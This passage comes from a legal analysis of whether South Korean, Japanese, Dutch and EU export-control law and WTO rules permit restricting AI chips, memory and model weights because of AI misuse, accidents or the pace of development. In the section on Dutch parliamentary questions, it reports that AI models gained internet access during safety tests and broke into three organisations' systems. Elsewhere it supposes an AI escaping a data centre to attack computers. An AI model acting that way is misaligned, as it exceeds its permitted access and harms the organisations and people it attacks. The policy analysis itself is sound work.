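The last item on the list gives the minister more discretion to announce other cases that require a licence because of a change in the international situation or a sudden event that harms national security. Read alone, that wording could cover an AI accident. But the paragraph concerns goods that somebody might divert to weapons, so an accident by itself would not be enough to require a licence.

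The government has nevertheless used situational licences widely. In 2024 it added 682 items in February and 243 in September to the list of goods that need a licence for export to Russia and Belarus, bringing the total to 1,402. They include construction machinery, batteries and machine tools. According to Chambers, the ministry chose the September items for their high risk of military end use, so it does not treat the licence as limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) still defines the catch-all in terms of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems.

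Both descriptions concern weapons, and in practice the controls focus on particular countries. Under the 2026 proposal, exporters who ask the authorities to classify catch-all items would have to choose the destination from a list of Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. Exports to an American laboratory are outside this system unless the exporter has reason to suspect that someone there is developing a weapon. The system would cover memory bought by a cult to help design a pathogen, but not memory bought by a firm to train an unsafe model.

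### Four grounds under Article 19

**Military use.** If a foreign army wanted memory chips for weapons research, the minister could join other governments in listing the chips or, for some buyers, require a situational licence. As in Japan, the military-use ground would hardly work against the American buyer.

**Misuse.** A listing meant to keep AI hardware from terrorist groups would fit both the purpose of Article 19 and the principles of the regimes. The Constitutional Court mentioned terrorism in its 2018 account of national security, and Wassenaar's members have undertaken to keep controlled goods from terrorists. A listing aimed at ordinary crime would be more doubtful. An attack that closed hospitals across the country might count as a social disaster, but fraud against bank customers would not.

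**Loss of control.** The procedure is a bigger obstacle here than the purpose. A South Korean minister could describe an AI accident as a threat to national security, with some support from the 2018 ruling, but would still have to find a regime or an equivalent group that had agreed to control the item. The Dutch government can impose a national control under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation without such an agreement.

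The wait might be short if the item was already on the list for military reasons, because the minister could refuse a licence without adding a new entry. But the refusal would raise the same objection that the Tokyo court accepted in 1969, that officials were using a power for a purpose it was not meant for. The minister could answer that national security is an express purpose of Article 19. The exporter would then dispute that selling one batch of memory endangered national security.

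As under EU law, the pace of AI development would be a ground for restriction only if it raised some other danger, such as an accident or an arms race. The minister would also need other governments to join a control that slowed their own companies. Kim Wan-ki argues that if South Korea were the first to use its economic power against another country, this could conflict with the constitutional commitment to international peace and with trade treaties, though he accepts measures taken in self-defence. Withholding memory chips to force American laboratories to slow down would look much like the first use of economic power he describes.

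### Know-how: the approval for national core technology

A separate law, the Industrial Technology Protection Act, covers national core technology, know-how the government has designated because its loss abroad could seriously harm the country's security and economy. This technology includes methods for designing and making advanced memory chips. A company that developed the technology with state research funding needs government approval to transfer it abroad. A company that paid for the research itself must notify the government beforehand, and the government can stop a transfer that would seriously harm national security.

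Kim Wan-ki lists this system separately from the controls on strategic technology, so one transfer may need clearance under both laws. For example, if SK hynix built a memory factory in the United States, the South Korean government could examine what process technology the company intended to share. But finished memory chips are goods, and selling them does not ordinarily transfer the method of making them.

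The control also fits AI risk badly because its purpose is to keep foreign competitors from acquiring South Korean knowledge. The law firm Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) describes the loss of semiconductor technology as a national security issue that extends beyond trade regulation. A minister could delay a foreign memory factory to protect that technology, and fewer factories might mean slower AI development. But an official who refused approval because of the pace of AI would be using the law for a purpose other than protecting technology.

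### Article 5: special measures

The heading of Article 5 is "Restrictions on Trade and other Special Measures". In the 2016 text, the trade minister may restrict or ban exports and imports in six situations:

- there is a war, commotion or natural disaster in South Korea or a country that trades with it;
- a trading partner does not respect South Korea's rights under treaties or international law;
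- a trading partner places unfair or discriminatory burdens on South Korean trade;
- the restriction is necessary to perform duties under treaties and international law to maintain international peace and security;
- international cooperation for world peace and security has drastically changed trading conditions, and this has hurt trade or is likely to;
- the restriction is necessary to protect the life, health and safety of people, the life and health of animals and plants, the environment or domestic resources.

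None of these requires the goods to have a military use or to be on the strategic list. The Act defines goods as movable property with a few exceptions, such as securities, so memory chips qualify. It also covers certain services and electronic products, and a presidential decree specifies which ones. A minister who wanted to restrict rented computing power or the transfer of a trained AI model would first have to check whether the decree covers it.

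The Enforcement Decree has an article on "Investigation and Consultation" for special measures, so the minister would presumably have to establish the facts and consult before imposing a ban. That process would produce a record that an exporter could later use in court.

The government seems to have used Article 5 mainly for sanctions. Chambers describes a special notice on "Implementation of Obligation for Maintaining International Peace and Security" as a main tool for carrying out UN and allied sanctions, and the notice's title closely follows the fourth ground. If a binding AI treaty dealt with threats to peace, the minister could probably implement it through a similar notice.

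The fifth ground has no clear equivalent in Dutch or Japanese law. It resembles the argument about foreign retaliation that the Tokyo court rejected in the 1969 exhibition case, but South Korean legislators have written it into the Act. If the United States and its allies restricted AI hardware and threatened South Korean companies that did not comply, the minister could cite the expected damage to trade. The ground still requires cooperation for world peace and security, so the American MATCH Act would qualify only if the minister could present it as part of such cooperation. The Dutch government's objections to the MATCH Act would make that difficult.

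The first ground might apply if an AI accident caused widespread disorder in a trading partner. The accident would not be a natural disaster, but the disorder might amount to a "commotion". The minister could not use this ground to prevent the first such accident.

### Whose life, health and safety?

The sixth ground comes closer to mentioning AI safety than anything else in the three countries' main export-control laws. It refers to people's safety as well as their lives and health, and does not require any intent to harm them.

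The ground does not specify where the people it protects must be. In the English translation, "domestic" limits only "resources", which suggests that the drafters did not mean to limit the rest of the list to South Korea. The Act also regulates exports, and when an exported product is dangerous, the people at risk are usually in the country that receives it. If the ground protected only people in South Korea, it would rarely apply to exports, except to prevent shortages at home.

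A company opposing the restriction would reply that the sixth ground lets the minister protect only South Koreans, and that protecting people in the United States is the American government's responsibility. It would argue that the drafters deliberately left other countries out of the sixth ground, since the first refers expressly to a war or disaster in South Korea "or any trading partner country". South Korea's Constitution also requires the state to protect its own citizens from disasters, a duty that Kim Wan-ki cites as a possible basis for economic-security laws.

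The minister may not need to win this argument, because an AI system that escaped from a data centre in Arizona could attack computers in Seoul. An export restriction could therefore be meant to protect people in South Korea even though the chips were abroad. The dispute would matter for harms that stayed abroad, such as an accident at an American factory that used AI to control its machines.

The ground could cover memory chips, because it does not limit the kind of goods. It is less clear that a ban on them would be "necessary". The link between a memory chip and an accident is indirect, as it is for chipmaking machines, so the minister would need evidence about the particular buyer or a technical threshold above which the danger rose. Article 3(2) also requires the government to restrict trade only to the minimum extent necessary for the purpose. If the American customer agreed to supply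 only laboratories with outside safety testing, for example, a court might find a ban unnecessary.

### Article 11: whale meat, sandstone and quotas

Article 11 is for restrictions on designated goods. The minister may ban their export or require approval for it as necessary for any of the following:

| Ground in the 2016 text | Possible use for AI risk |
|---|---|
| Obligations under treaties and generally accepted international law | Strong, if an AI treaty required export restrictions |
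| Protection of biological resources | None |
| Economic cooperation with trading partners | Weak, unless a partner asked for limits |
| Supply of materials for national defence | Only to keep memory at home for the armed forces |
| Development of science and technology | Weak, since the aim would be to slow a technology |
| Other trade and industrial policy needs set out in a presidential decree | Uncertain, and limited to those policies |

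Human life, health and safety are not on this list. A minister who wanted to use them would have to rely on Article 5.

South Korea's past uses of Article 11 are modest. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Sanctions 2025*, report that the country bans exports of whale meat, natural granite and sandstone, and dog fur, and requires approval to export certain kinds of silica sand, marble and steel. The whale meat ban shows that the government can prohibit exports of a product to all buyers in every country, but it does little to show whether a minister may stop a major industrial export because of what others might later do with it.

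The steel controls may be more relevant. Kim Wan-ki mentions the steel quotas that the United States obtained under its Trade Expansion Act, and South Korea's approval requirement may be meant to keep exports within them. If so, South Korea has already limited exports of an industrial product to an ally at that ally's insistence.

Article 11 would also suit a limit on the pace of AI development better than an ordinary licence would. Under Article 11(6) the minister may limit quantity, price, specifications and the areas to which companies may export. A treaty could allow each member a fixed amount of AI memory per year, and the minister could divide it among exporters without having to decide whether any one customer was dangerous. Approvals would normally last a year, which would fit an annual quota.

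South Korea would have to have signed and promulgated the treaty under its Constitution. The Constitution gives such treaties the same force as domestic law, so the minister would not have to argue that the pace of AI development is a matter of "national security". A political declaration would not be enough unless the government could show that it reflected generally accepted international law, which seems unlikely for a new rule about AI.

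### How much did the National Assembly delegate?

Exporters' best objection to an AI-safety ban under Article 5 would be that it bypasses limits set elsewhere in the Act. Legislators wrote detailed rules for dangerous goods in Article 19 and tied the strategic list to international cooperation. They loosened that condition in 2024 but did not remove it. If the minister could use Article 5 to ban the export of any chip to protect people's safety, the condition would mean little.

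The size of the industry supports this objection. South Korea's goods exports equaled 37.6% of its GDP in 2023, the highest share in the G20, according to figures that Kim Wan-ki cites from the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. SK hynix could argue that legislators would not have put the power to stop a leading export in a line about animals and plants. It could add that the Act's purpose clause mentions economic growth and fair trade but not safety, and that the National Assembly dealt with the dangers of AI separately, in the AI Basic Act.

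The minister would have some good answers. Articles 5 and 19 both cover international peace and security, so legislators evidently did not intend Article 19 to exclude every other power. A strategic listing creates a lasting licence system, whereas the heading of Article 5 suggests that it is for exceptional measures. "Safety of people" is also ordinary language, and a court would need a reason to read it as excluding a particular cause of death.

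The Constitution allows the government to restrict freedoms for national security, public order or public welfare, but only under an act and only as far as necessary, and the government may not destroy the essential content of a right. Kim Wan-ki thinks a long ban on almost all exports of chipmaking equipment could threaten the manufacturers' survival and might violate the essence of their freedom to do business. A year-long ban on all high-bandwidth memory exports would raise the same problem for SK hynix, but a licence requirement for a few types of memory would not.

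Restrictions must also be precise because breaking them can be a crime. Breaking a restriction that the government imposes because of war, disaster or similar events can bring up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods, according to Chambers. People must be able to tell beforehand what the law forbids. A notice that banned exports "to unsafe AI laboratories" would fail that test, but one that named a bandwidth and a capacity would probably pass.

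Even if a court found a ban unlawful, it might not award SK hynix compensation. Kim and colleagues explain that the State Compensation Act requires an official to have broken the law intentionally or negligently. An official who followed a plausible reading of an untested provision might have done neither. The Japanese exhibitors lost their damages claim in 1969 for much the same reason.

### Four grounds under the general power

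The results differ considerably from those under Article 19.

| AI-risk ground | Article 5 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Through treaty duties or UN sanctions; otherwise better suited to Article 19 | Treaty obligations |
| Misuse | Life, health and safety, if the link to harm is close | Treaty obligations |
| Loss of control | Life, health and safety; the best textual basis, but untested | Treaty obligations |
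| Pace | Only through misuse or loss of control | Treaty obligations, with quotas |

For misuse, the minister would need to show that the restriction would keep the chips from the people who would cause the harm. This would be possible for a supplier that had repeatedly sold to criminals, but much harder for a well-run American company whose products pass through many hands.

For loss of control, Article 5 would be most useful shortly after an accident, as the basis for a temporary restriction on exports to the company responsible. The minister could cite the accident as evidence and lift the restriction once the company had made its systems safer. A permanent ban on memory exports to all frontier laboratories, imposed before any accident, would be open to every objection about delegation.

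Slowing the pace of AI development is the weakest ground for using Article 5. The minister would have to prove that slower development would save lives and that withholding South Korean memory would slow development. The second point would be easier for South Korea to prove than for most countries because its companies have a large share of the market. But American companies could turn to Micron, which also makes high-bandwidth memory, and South Korean exporters would cite that as evidence that the ban was costly and unnecessary.

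## Japan's 2019 controls on chip materials for South Korea, and the WTO rules

Japan and South Korea have already used export-control powers against each other. In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three chip materials bound for South Korea, citing security. South Korea believed that Japan was retaliating over court rulings about wartime forced labour. It complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) but withdrew the complaint in 2023, before a ruling. A government that restricted exports because of AI risk could face a similar complaint under the same rules.

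### Three materials and two lists

The materials were photoresist, the light-sensitive film on a wafer; hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in flexible displays. Until July 2019 exporters could send them to South Korean customers under a bulk licence. METI then required an individual licence for each contract. It also proposed removing South Korea from its "white countries", the trusted destinations exempt from Japan's catch-all control.

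| In force | Change | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2019 | Japan requires individual licences for the three materials | METI guidelines |
| 28 August 2019 | Japan removes South Korea from its trusted list | Cabinet Order amending the Export Trade Control Order |
| 18 September 2019 | South Korea moves Japan to a less trusted category | Trade ministry notice |
| 23 March 2023 | Japan allows bulk licences for the three materials again | METI circular notices |
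| 24 April 2023 | South Korea restores Japan's status | Trade ministry notice |
| 21 July 2023 | Japan restores South Korea's status | Cabinet Order |

The Japanese measures were narrower than many reports suggested. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) says that exporters with strict internal controls could still use other kinds of bulk licence for most listed goods. The only photoresists that needed a licence were those for EUV lithography, and the only fluorinated polyimides that needed one were those for certain new uses. Most hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking did need a licence. A Japanese official told the Associated Press (2019) that the change would delay approvals by 90 days on average. According to CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019), the first approvals took 30 to 40 days for EUV photoresists and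 50 to 90 days for hydrogen fluoride gas.

South Korea's response was broader in one respect, because it normally required individual licences for all strategic items going to Japan. The ministry reserved Japan's new category for countries that belonged to the four regimes but, in its view, did not run their controls according to the regimes' principles. In a public consultation, 91% of responses supported the change, according to *Korea strips Japan of preferred trade partner status* (Nam, 2019).

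### What each government said

METI said that "inappropriate incidents" had occurred in exports to South Korea and that the two countries' officials had not held talks to resolve them. It refused to describe the incidents, on the ground that they involved individual companies' business. CISTEC suggested several candidates from press reports and South Korean parliamentary records:

- South Korean chipmakers had sent about 4,000 tonnes of Japanese hydrogen fluoride to their factories in China in 2018, with South Korean permission, although Japanese licences would have covered use only in South Korea.
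- South Korean exporters had recorded 39,650 kg of hydrogen fluoride as shipped to Japan, but Japanese statistics showed only 120 kg arriving.
- South Korean authorities had detected 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015.

These would be ordinary reasons for closer licensing, but METI never confirmed that they were its reasons. CISTEC is also not neutral in the dispute, because it set out to show that South Korea had misunderstood the controls.

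The political background made the official explanation harder to believe. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate four people it had forced to work during colonial rule. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. When the government announced the controls, the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, cited national security but also a "lack of trust" after the two countries had failed to find satisfactory solutions. METI's minister, Hiroshige Seko, said the downgrade was "not a countermeasure", The Japan Times (2019) reported. But he, Suga and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had all mentioned forced labour when explaining the loss of trust, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Trade and Security Approaches/Frictions, and the Japan-South Korea Dispute* (2021).

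South Korea's reasons were open to similar doubts. Its ministry said it was improving its system, but the ministry announced the new category only weeks after Japan's measures. METI said it would regard the change as "arbitrary and illegitimate" unless South Korea answered its questions about the reasons, according to WorldECR's *Japan questions South Korea on 'rationale' for countermeasures*.

### A complaint without a ruling

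South Korea filed its WTO complaint (DS590) on 11 September 2019. It challenged the individual licences for the three materials but not its removal from the trusted list. After talks failed, the WTO established a panel on 29 July 2020. South Korea told the WTO that the licences had caused delays, uncertainty and costs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. It had little evidence of harm, since its trade ministry had said in October 2019 that it had no reports of actual damage to production.

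The panel never issued a report. In March 2023 the South Korean government announced that it would compensate forced-labour victims without asking Japan to contribute. The two countries' leaders met on 16 March, and a week later METI brought the three materials back under bulk licences through a *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023). South Korea finished withdrawing its complaint the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan* (2023).

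Each country restored the other to its trusted list over the next four months. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Restores South Korea to White List After 4 Years* reported that Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's minister at the time, attributed the decision to a strict check of South Korea's export-control system. METI had reviewed that system with South Korean officials in April. Still, the timing suggests that the compensation plan mattered at least as much.

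Ministries or the Cabinet made all of these changes without a parliamentary vote, and METI did not need a Cabinet Order for the three materials. During the almost four years that the controls lasted, neither a court nor a WTO panel decided whether Japan's stated security reason was the real one. In 1969 the Tokyo court had examined whether MITI's stated reason was genuine because exhibitors sued over 19 refusals. In 2019 METI mostly granted the licences, so exporters had less reason to sue. The dispute is good evidence of what a ministry can do in practice, but little evidence of whether a court would accept a security reason that officials had adopted for another purpose.

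### The ban on export restrictions

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) contains the WTO's basic rules on trade in goods. It binds Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and the EU is also a WTO member. Article XI prohibits governments from banning or restricting exports through quotas, licences or other measures, apart from duties and taxes. Article I requires equal treatment of all members, and Article XIII requires any permitted restriction to apply equally to them.

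Slow licensing can also break Article XI. In 1988 a GATT panel examined Japan's export licensing of semiconductors, after Japan had agreed with the United States to stop its companies from selling them too cheaply. The panel found that delays of up to three months in issuing licences unlawfully restricted exports. A Dutch, Japanese or South Korean licence requirement based on AI risk would therefore probably need an exception, even if officials eventually approved most applications.

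The Japan Institute of International Affairs points out that ordinary security controls also conflict with all three articles, because they treat destinations differently by design. Governments rely on the following exceptions.

| Exception | What it covers | What a government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article XX(b) | Measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health | A real contribution to the aim, no reasonable milder alternative, no unjustifiable discrimination |
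| Article XXI(b)(ii) | Trade in arms, and in other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment | The link to military supply, and a plausible security interest |
| Article XXI(b)(iii) | Action in time of war or other emergency in international relations | The emergency, its timing, and a plausible security interest |
| Article XXI(c) | Obligations under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security | An obligation that requires the measure |

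Another part of Article XXI(b) covers materials for nuclear fission, which no AI-risk control on chips would need.

### What counts as an emergency

Under Article XXI(b), a government may take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Governments long disagreed about whether these words leave that judgment entirely to the government taking the action. The United States held that they do, and in 2020 it told WTO members that a panel could not review Japan's use of the exception against South Korea, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception*.

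A WTO panel had rejected that view the year before. Ukraine had complained in 2016 that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail. In *Russia - Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that a government decides what it considers necessary, but a panel decides objectively whether there was an emergency and whether the government acted while it lasted.

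The panel described an emergency in international relations as a situation of armed conflict, open or latent, of heightened tension or crisis, or of general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disagreements did not qualify unless they gave rise to military interests or interests in maintaining law and public order. The panel found that an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014.

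The panel also required Russia to act in good faith, which meant stating its security interests and showing that the restrictions were at least plausibly related to them. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely a government has to state those interests. Russia met this test easily, but Saudi Arabia failed it in a 2020 case. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar and refused to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari company's sports channels. That panel accepted that there was an emergency, but found that the refusal to prosecute had no plausible connection with it.

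WTO panels adopted a stricter definition of an emergency in the metals cases. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, defending them as national-security measures. In December 2022 panels ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, and none found that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency, according to Third World Network. In the Chinese case the panel held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity or severity, and that the measure must coincide with it in time, as Kobayashi explains in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*. A separate panel that month found that the situation in Hong Kong, whatever its effect on human rights there, was not grave enough to justify American rules on labelling goods from the territory.

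These rulings differ in legal status. WTO members adopted the Russian report on 26 April 2019, so it settled that dispute, although later panels do not have to follow it. The United States appealed the metals rulings to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 and has had no members since December 2020, according to METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*. The WTO cannot adopt a report while it is under appeal, so the metals rulings bind nobody, though their reasoning can still persuade another panel.

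A government that lost a case over AI-risk controls could also prevent a binding ruling by appealing, as South Korea did in January 2021 after losing to Japan over duties on steel bars. The EU belongs to an arrangement for arbitrating appeals, which Japan joined in 2023, but it applies only between members, and the United States is not one. An American complaint against a Dutch export restriction could therefore end without a binding ruling, and the United States might then retaliate without WTO permission.

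### Would Japan have won?

If the panel in DS590 had ruled, it would probably have had to interpret the military-supply exception in Article XXI(b)(ii) for the first time. The Japan Institute of International Affairs considered the other parts of Article XXI(b) inapplicable because there was no nuclear material and the two countries' dispute was not an emergency. The military-supply exception covers "other goods and materials" and indirect supply, so it could include a chemical that passed through a factory before reaching an army. But Japan would have had to show that the trade was "for the purpose of" supplying a military establishment, and a panel might have read that phrase narrowly.

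The institute thought that the ministers' remarks on forced labour could have been evidence of bad faith. But panels also infer a measure's purpose from its design. Japan could have pointed out that the three materials were on the regimes' lists, but it would have needed to explain why it chose these three out of many listed items and why it refused talks after introducing the controls. A government that used a military listing to slow AI development would likewise have to explain its choice of product and timing.

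### Testing the four AI-risk grounds

**Military use** fits Article XXI(b)(ii) if the chips or machines would help to supply an army. A chipmaking machine would do so only indirectly, which the text allows, but the purpose is harder to show when the machine's output goes to thousands of civilian customers and a few military ones. If the buyer's country was at war, the exporting government could also rely on the exception for emergencies.

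**Misuse** seldom involves a military establishment. A government that feared criminals would use AI to attack hospitals or make a pathogen could invoke Article XX(b), which covers measures to protect human life. It would have to show that the restriction made a real contribution to that goal and that no milder measure was reasonably available. In a 2011 case, China argued that its export restrictions on coke and other materials reduced the pollution from making them. The panel rejected the argument, partly because China could regulate the polluters directly. The Netherlands would be in a somewhat better position, because it cannot regulate a cloud company in Arizona.

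**Loss of control** also fits Article XX(b), which does not require that anyone intend harm. The most useful precedent is a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres. Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones, and mosquitoes that carry dengue fever and malaria breed in discarded tyres. The Appellate Body accepted this indirect link and did not require Brazil to quantify the benefit, as long as sound evidence supported its reasoning. But it ruled against the ban as Brazil applied it, because Brazil had exempted neighbouring countries for reasons unrelated to health.

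A minister could use the first part of that ruling to defend a control on AI hardware against the objection that the harm is several steps away. But scientists knew how mosquitoes spread dengue, whereas no comparable evidence connects a particular chipmaking machine with an AI accident. The second part would make it harder to defend a Dutch rule that exempted buyers inside the EU. Because it is unsettled whether Article XX(b) lets a government protect people in other countries, a government would do better to argue that an escaped AI system could harm its own population.

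The emergency exception could justify a restriction only after a crisis had begun. If an AI system had disabled power grids in several countries and governments were accusing each other of the attacks, a panel might find an emergency even under the stricter metals definition. A precautionary restriction imposed before any such crisis would fail because the government would not have acted "in time of" an emergency.

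Slowing the **pace** of AI development is the hardest ground to defend. Article XX(b) would apply only if the government could show that slower development would save lives and that its restriction would slow development. The complaining country could also allege an economic motive, as an exporter could under EU law. Rapid progress at laboratories in a friendly country is not an emergency either. A government could possibly tax exports instead, because Article XI exempts duties. However, South Korea's trade agreement with the United States generally forbids taxes on exports between the two.

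Companies cannot bring WTO cases, so much would depend on which government complained. The American government has argued that nobody may review a country's claim of essential security, so challenging a Dutch control defended under Article XXI would be awkward for it. It would not have that problem if the Dutch government instead relied on the exception for protecting human life in Article XX(b).

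### What a Security Council decision would change

Under Article XXI(c), a government needs to show only that the UN Charter obliges it to act, so it would not have to prove an emergency or the danger of a particular sale. CISTEC argues that two Security Council resolutions already support ordinary export controls. Resolution 1373 requires states to keep resources from terrorists, and Resolution 1540 requires them to control exports that could help non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

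These resolutions would help justify restrictions aimed at misuse involving such weapons. If a government had evidence that a cult wanted processors to design a pathogen, it could describe its refusal as carrying out Resolution 1540. The duty is too general to justify refusing an ordinary cloud company, because neither resolution requires governments to withhold computing hardware from civilian customers.

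A new Security Council resolution could cover all four grounds, including pace, if it required states to restrict specified chips or machines. The Council has imposed similar product restrictions on North Korea, including limits on petroleum. For a new resolution, the Council would first have to determine that there was a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A recommendation would not be enough, because Article XXI(c) covers only obligations. The United States and China, where most frontier laboratories are, can each veto a decision.

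A binding resolution would also give officials in all three countries a reason for refusing an export that their own export-control rules already recognise.

Without the Council, governments that signed an AI treaty could ask WTO members for a waiver, which would protect them from complaints by countries that had stayed out. In 2003 members granted one for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants to keep rebel groups from financing wars. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, though in practice they decide by consensus.

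### Can companies rely on WTO rules in national courts?

An exporter would rather challenge a refusal at home than wait for a foreign government to complain at the WTO. The Dutch Constitution lets judges set aside Dutch rules that conflict with certain treaty provisions, but the EU is responsible for trade policy, so the EU Court of Justice decides what effect the GATT has. In *International Fruit Company* (1972), a case referred by a Dutch court, importers who had been refused certificates for foreign apples relied on Article XI. The Court held that the GATT did not give them enforceable rights. It took the same approach to the WTO agreements in *Portugal v Council* (1999). It allows exceptions where an EU measure was meant to implement a particular WTO obligation or expressly refers to one, but neither exception clearly applies to dual-use controls.

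ASML could still use Article XI indirectly, because EU judges interpret EU law in line with international agreements where they can. The Court referred to Article XI in *Werner* when it decided that a licence requirement was a restriction on exports. The European Commission has a stronger remedy than a company does, because it could in principle ask the Court to rule that a Dutch export control breaks WTO rules. It won a similar case in 2020 over a Hungarian law on foreign universities that broke WTO rules on services.

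Japan's Constitution requires the government to observe treaties faithfully, and most Japanese lawyers rank treaties above statutes. The courts have nonetheless been unwilling to let companies enforce the GATT. Necktie makers in Kyoto sued the state because restrictions on imported raw silk had raised their costs. In 1984 the Kyoto District Court held that a breach of the GATT might expose Japan to action by other countries but did not void the law, and the Supreme Court dismissed the makers' appeal in 1990. Because that case concerned a statute, Tokyo Electron could argue that a METI refusal, which ranks below a statute, should give way to a treaty. Relying on FEFTA's own requirement that controls be the minimum necessary would be safer.

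South Korean courts have gone further, though not in favour of private companies. In 2005, in a dispute between two public bodies, the Supreme Court struck down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce for school meals, because it conflicted with the GATT. In 2009, when a Chinese tile maker challenged anti-dumping duties, the court held that a private company could not rely directly on the WTO agreement to have a government measure annulled. If SK hynix relied on Article XI to challenge an export ban, the court would probably reject the argument for the same reason. The company could still ask the judges to take the GATT into account when deciding whether the ban was the minimum necessary under the Foreign Trade Act.

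## Three sample AI-risk measures tested under each law

A court would judge a particular rule, and its details can change the result. The three measures below are hypothetical.

- **Measure A** requires a licence to export AI processors and high-bandwidth memory above a performance threshold. Officials refuse it if the buyer cannot show that somebody tests the AI systems running on the chips for safety. The grounds are misuse and loss of control.
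- **Measure B** caps the number of chipmaking machines that companies may ship each year to all destinations together. The ground is pace.
- **Measure C** requires a licence to send the weights of a frontier model abroad. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's supervision. The grounds are again misuse and loss of control.

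The verdicts on them are readings of the legal texts, not rulings, and a judge might read the same words differently.

### What the domestic AI laws could contribute

An exporter might argue that the law does not recognise runaway AI as a danger. Each government could cite its own AI statute in response, though the three statutes differ considerably.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". A recital gives examples, including help with making biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems of control. EU legislators therefore placed both misuse and loss of control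 under a definition that includes public security, the term on which Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation depends.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, describes AI safety in terms of protecting citizens' lives, bodies and property. Developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 calculations, the threshold set by the enforcement decree, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for responding to accidents. The Act's wording on safety is close to the "life, health and safety of people" in Article 5 of the Foreign Trade Act. But its reference to citizens would help an exporter argue that the minister may protect only people in South Korea.

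Japan's AI law of 2025 offers less support. It states that improper use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and it lets the government investigate and give guidance. It contains no penalties, computing threshold or duty to test models. It also gives AI's importance to Japan's security as a reason to strengthen Japanese research. METI could cite the law as evidence of misuse, but the law hardly addresses accidents.

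None of the three laws requires a licence for exports. The South Korean act mentions foreign markets mainly to help companies enter them. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban EU companies from selling prohibited AI systems abroad, but the final AI Act left out the ban. An exporter could therefore argue that legislators had considered the dangers of AI and chosen to put duties on developers instead of restricting trade. The laws are good evidence of a danger but weak evidence that an export ban is a suitable response. They do not support the pace ground, because all three promote AI development.

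### What officials and lawyers have said

Dutch ministers have described the purpose of export controls in fairly general terms. When members of parliament asked whether the controls had economic purposes, the government answered in the 2024–2025 session that they served to strengthen "(inter)national security" and prevent undesired end use. In February 2024, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then the trade minister, had connected undesired end use with advanced weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Curbs on ASML 'to Stop Use of Advanced Chips by China Military'*. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister in June 2026, spoke more broadly in Washington that month, saying he wanted to keep sensitive technology from ending up "where it could harm our security", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. An AI accident could harm Dutch security, but he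 was talking about sales of ASML's machines to China.

Dutch members of parliament have raised AI misuse and loss of control, but as matters of AI policy and cybersecurity. In April 2026 El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) asked whether the uncontrolled spread of advanced models increased the risk of cyberattacks and automated fraud. In August El Boujdaini and Zwinkels (2026) asked about models from the AI developer Anthropic that had gained internet access during safety tests because of a configuration error and had broken into three organisations' systems. They addressed these questions to ministers responsible for justice and the economy, not to the trade minister, who signs export controls.

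Japan's METI justified its 2023 equipment rules by citing the danger that the equipment would be diverted to military use. South Korea's trade ministry cited international peace and national security for its 2024 additions to export controls. Neither justification addresses whether the risk of an AI accident or the pace of AI development could be a reason to stop an export.

Shin & Kim's *인권을 근거로 부과되는 수출통제 및 제재* (2022), a South Korean law firm's paper on human-rights sanctions, describes how Western governments began to treat abuses outside their territory as threats to their own national security. The firm regards export controls based on human rights as a departure from their traditional purposes. A government could similarly argue that AI accidents abroad threaten its national security. But EU legislators wrote the human-rights control on surveillance technology into Article 5 of the Dual-Use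 Regulation instead of leaving officials to infer it, and the reform became law almost five years after the Commission proposed it.

Other writers would be more sceptical. Tagami and Morimoto want METI to show more than a possibility of diversion, and that would count against all three measures. In South Korea, Kim Wan-ki accepts economic-security controls within constitutional limits, which would leave more room for a licence requirement than for a cap.

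### Measure A: chips only for buyers that test

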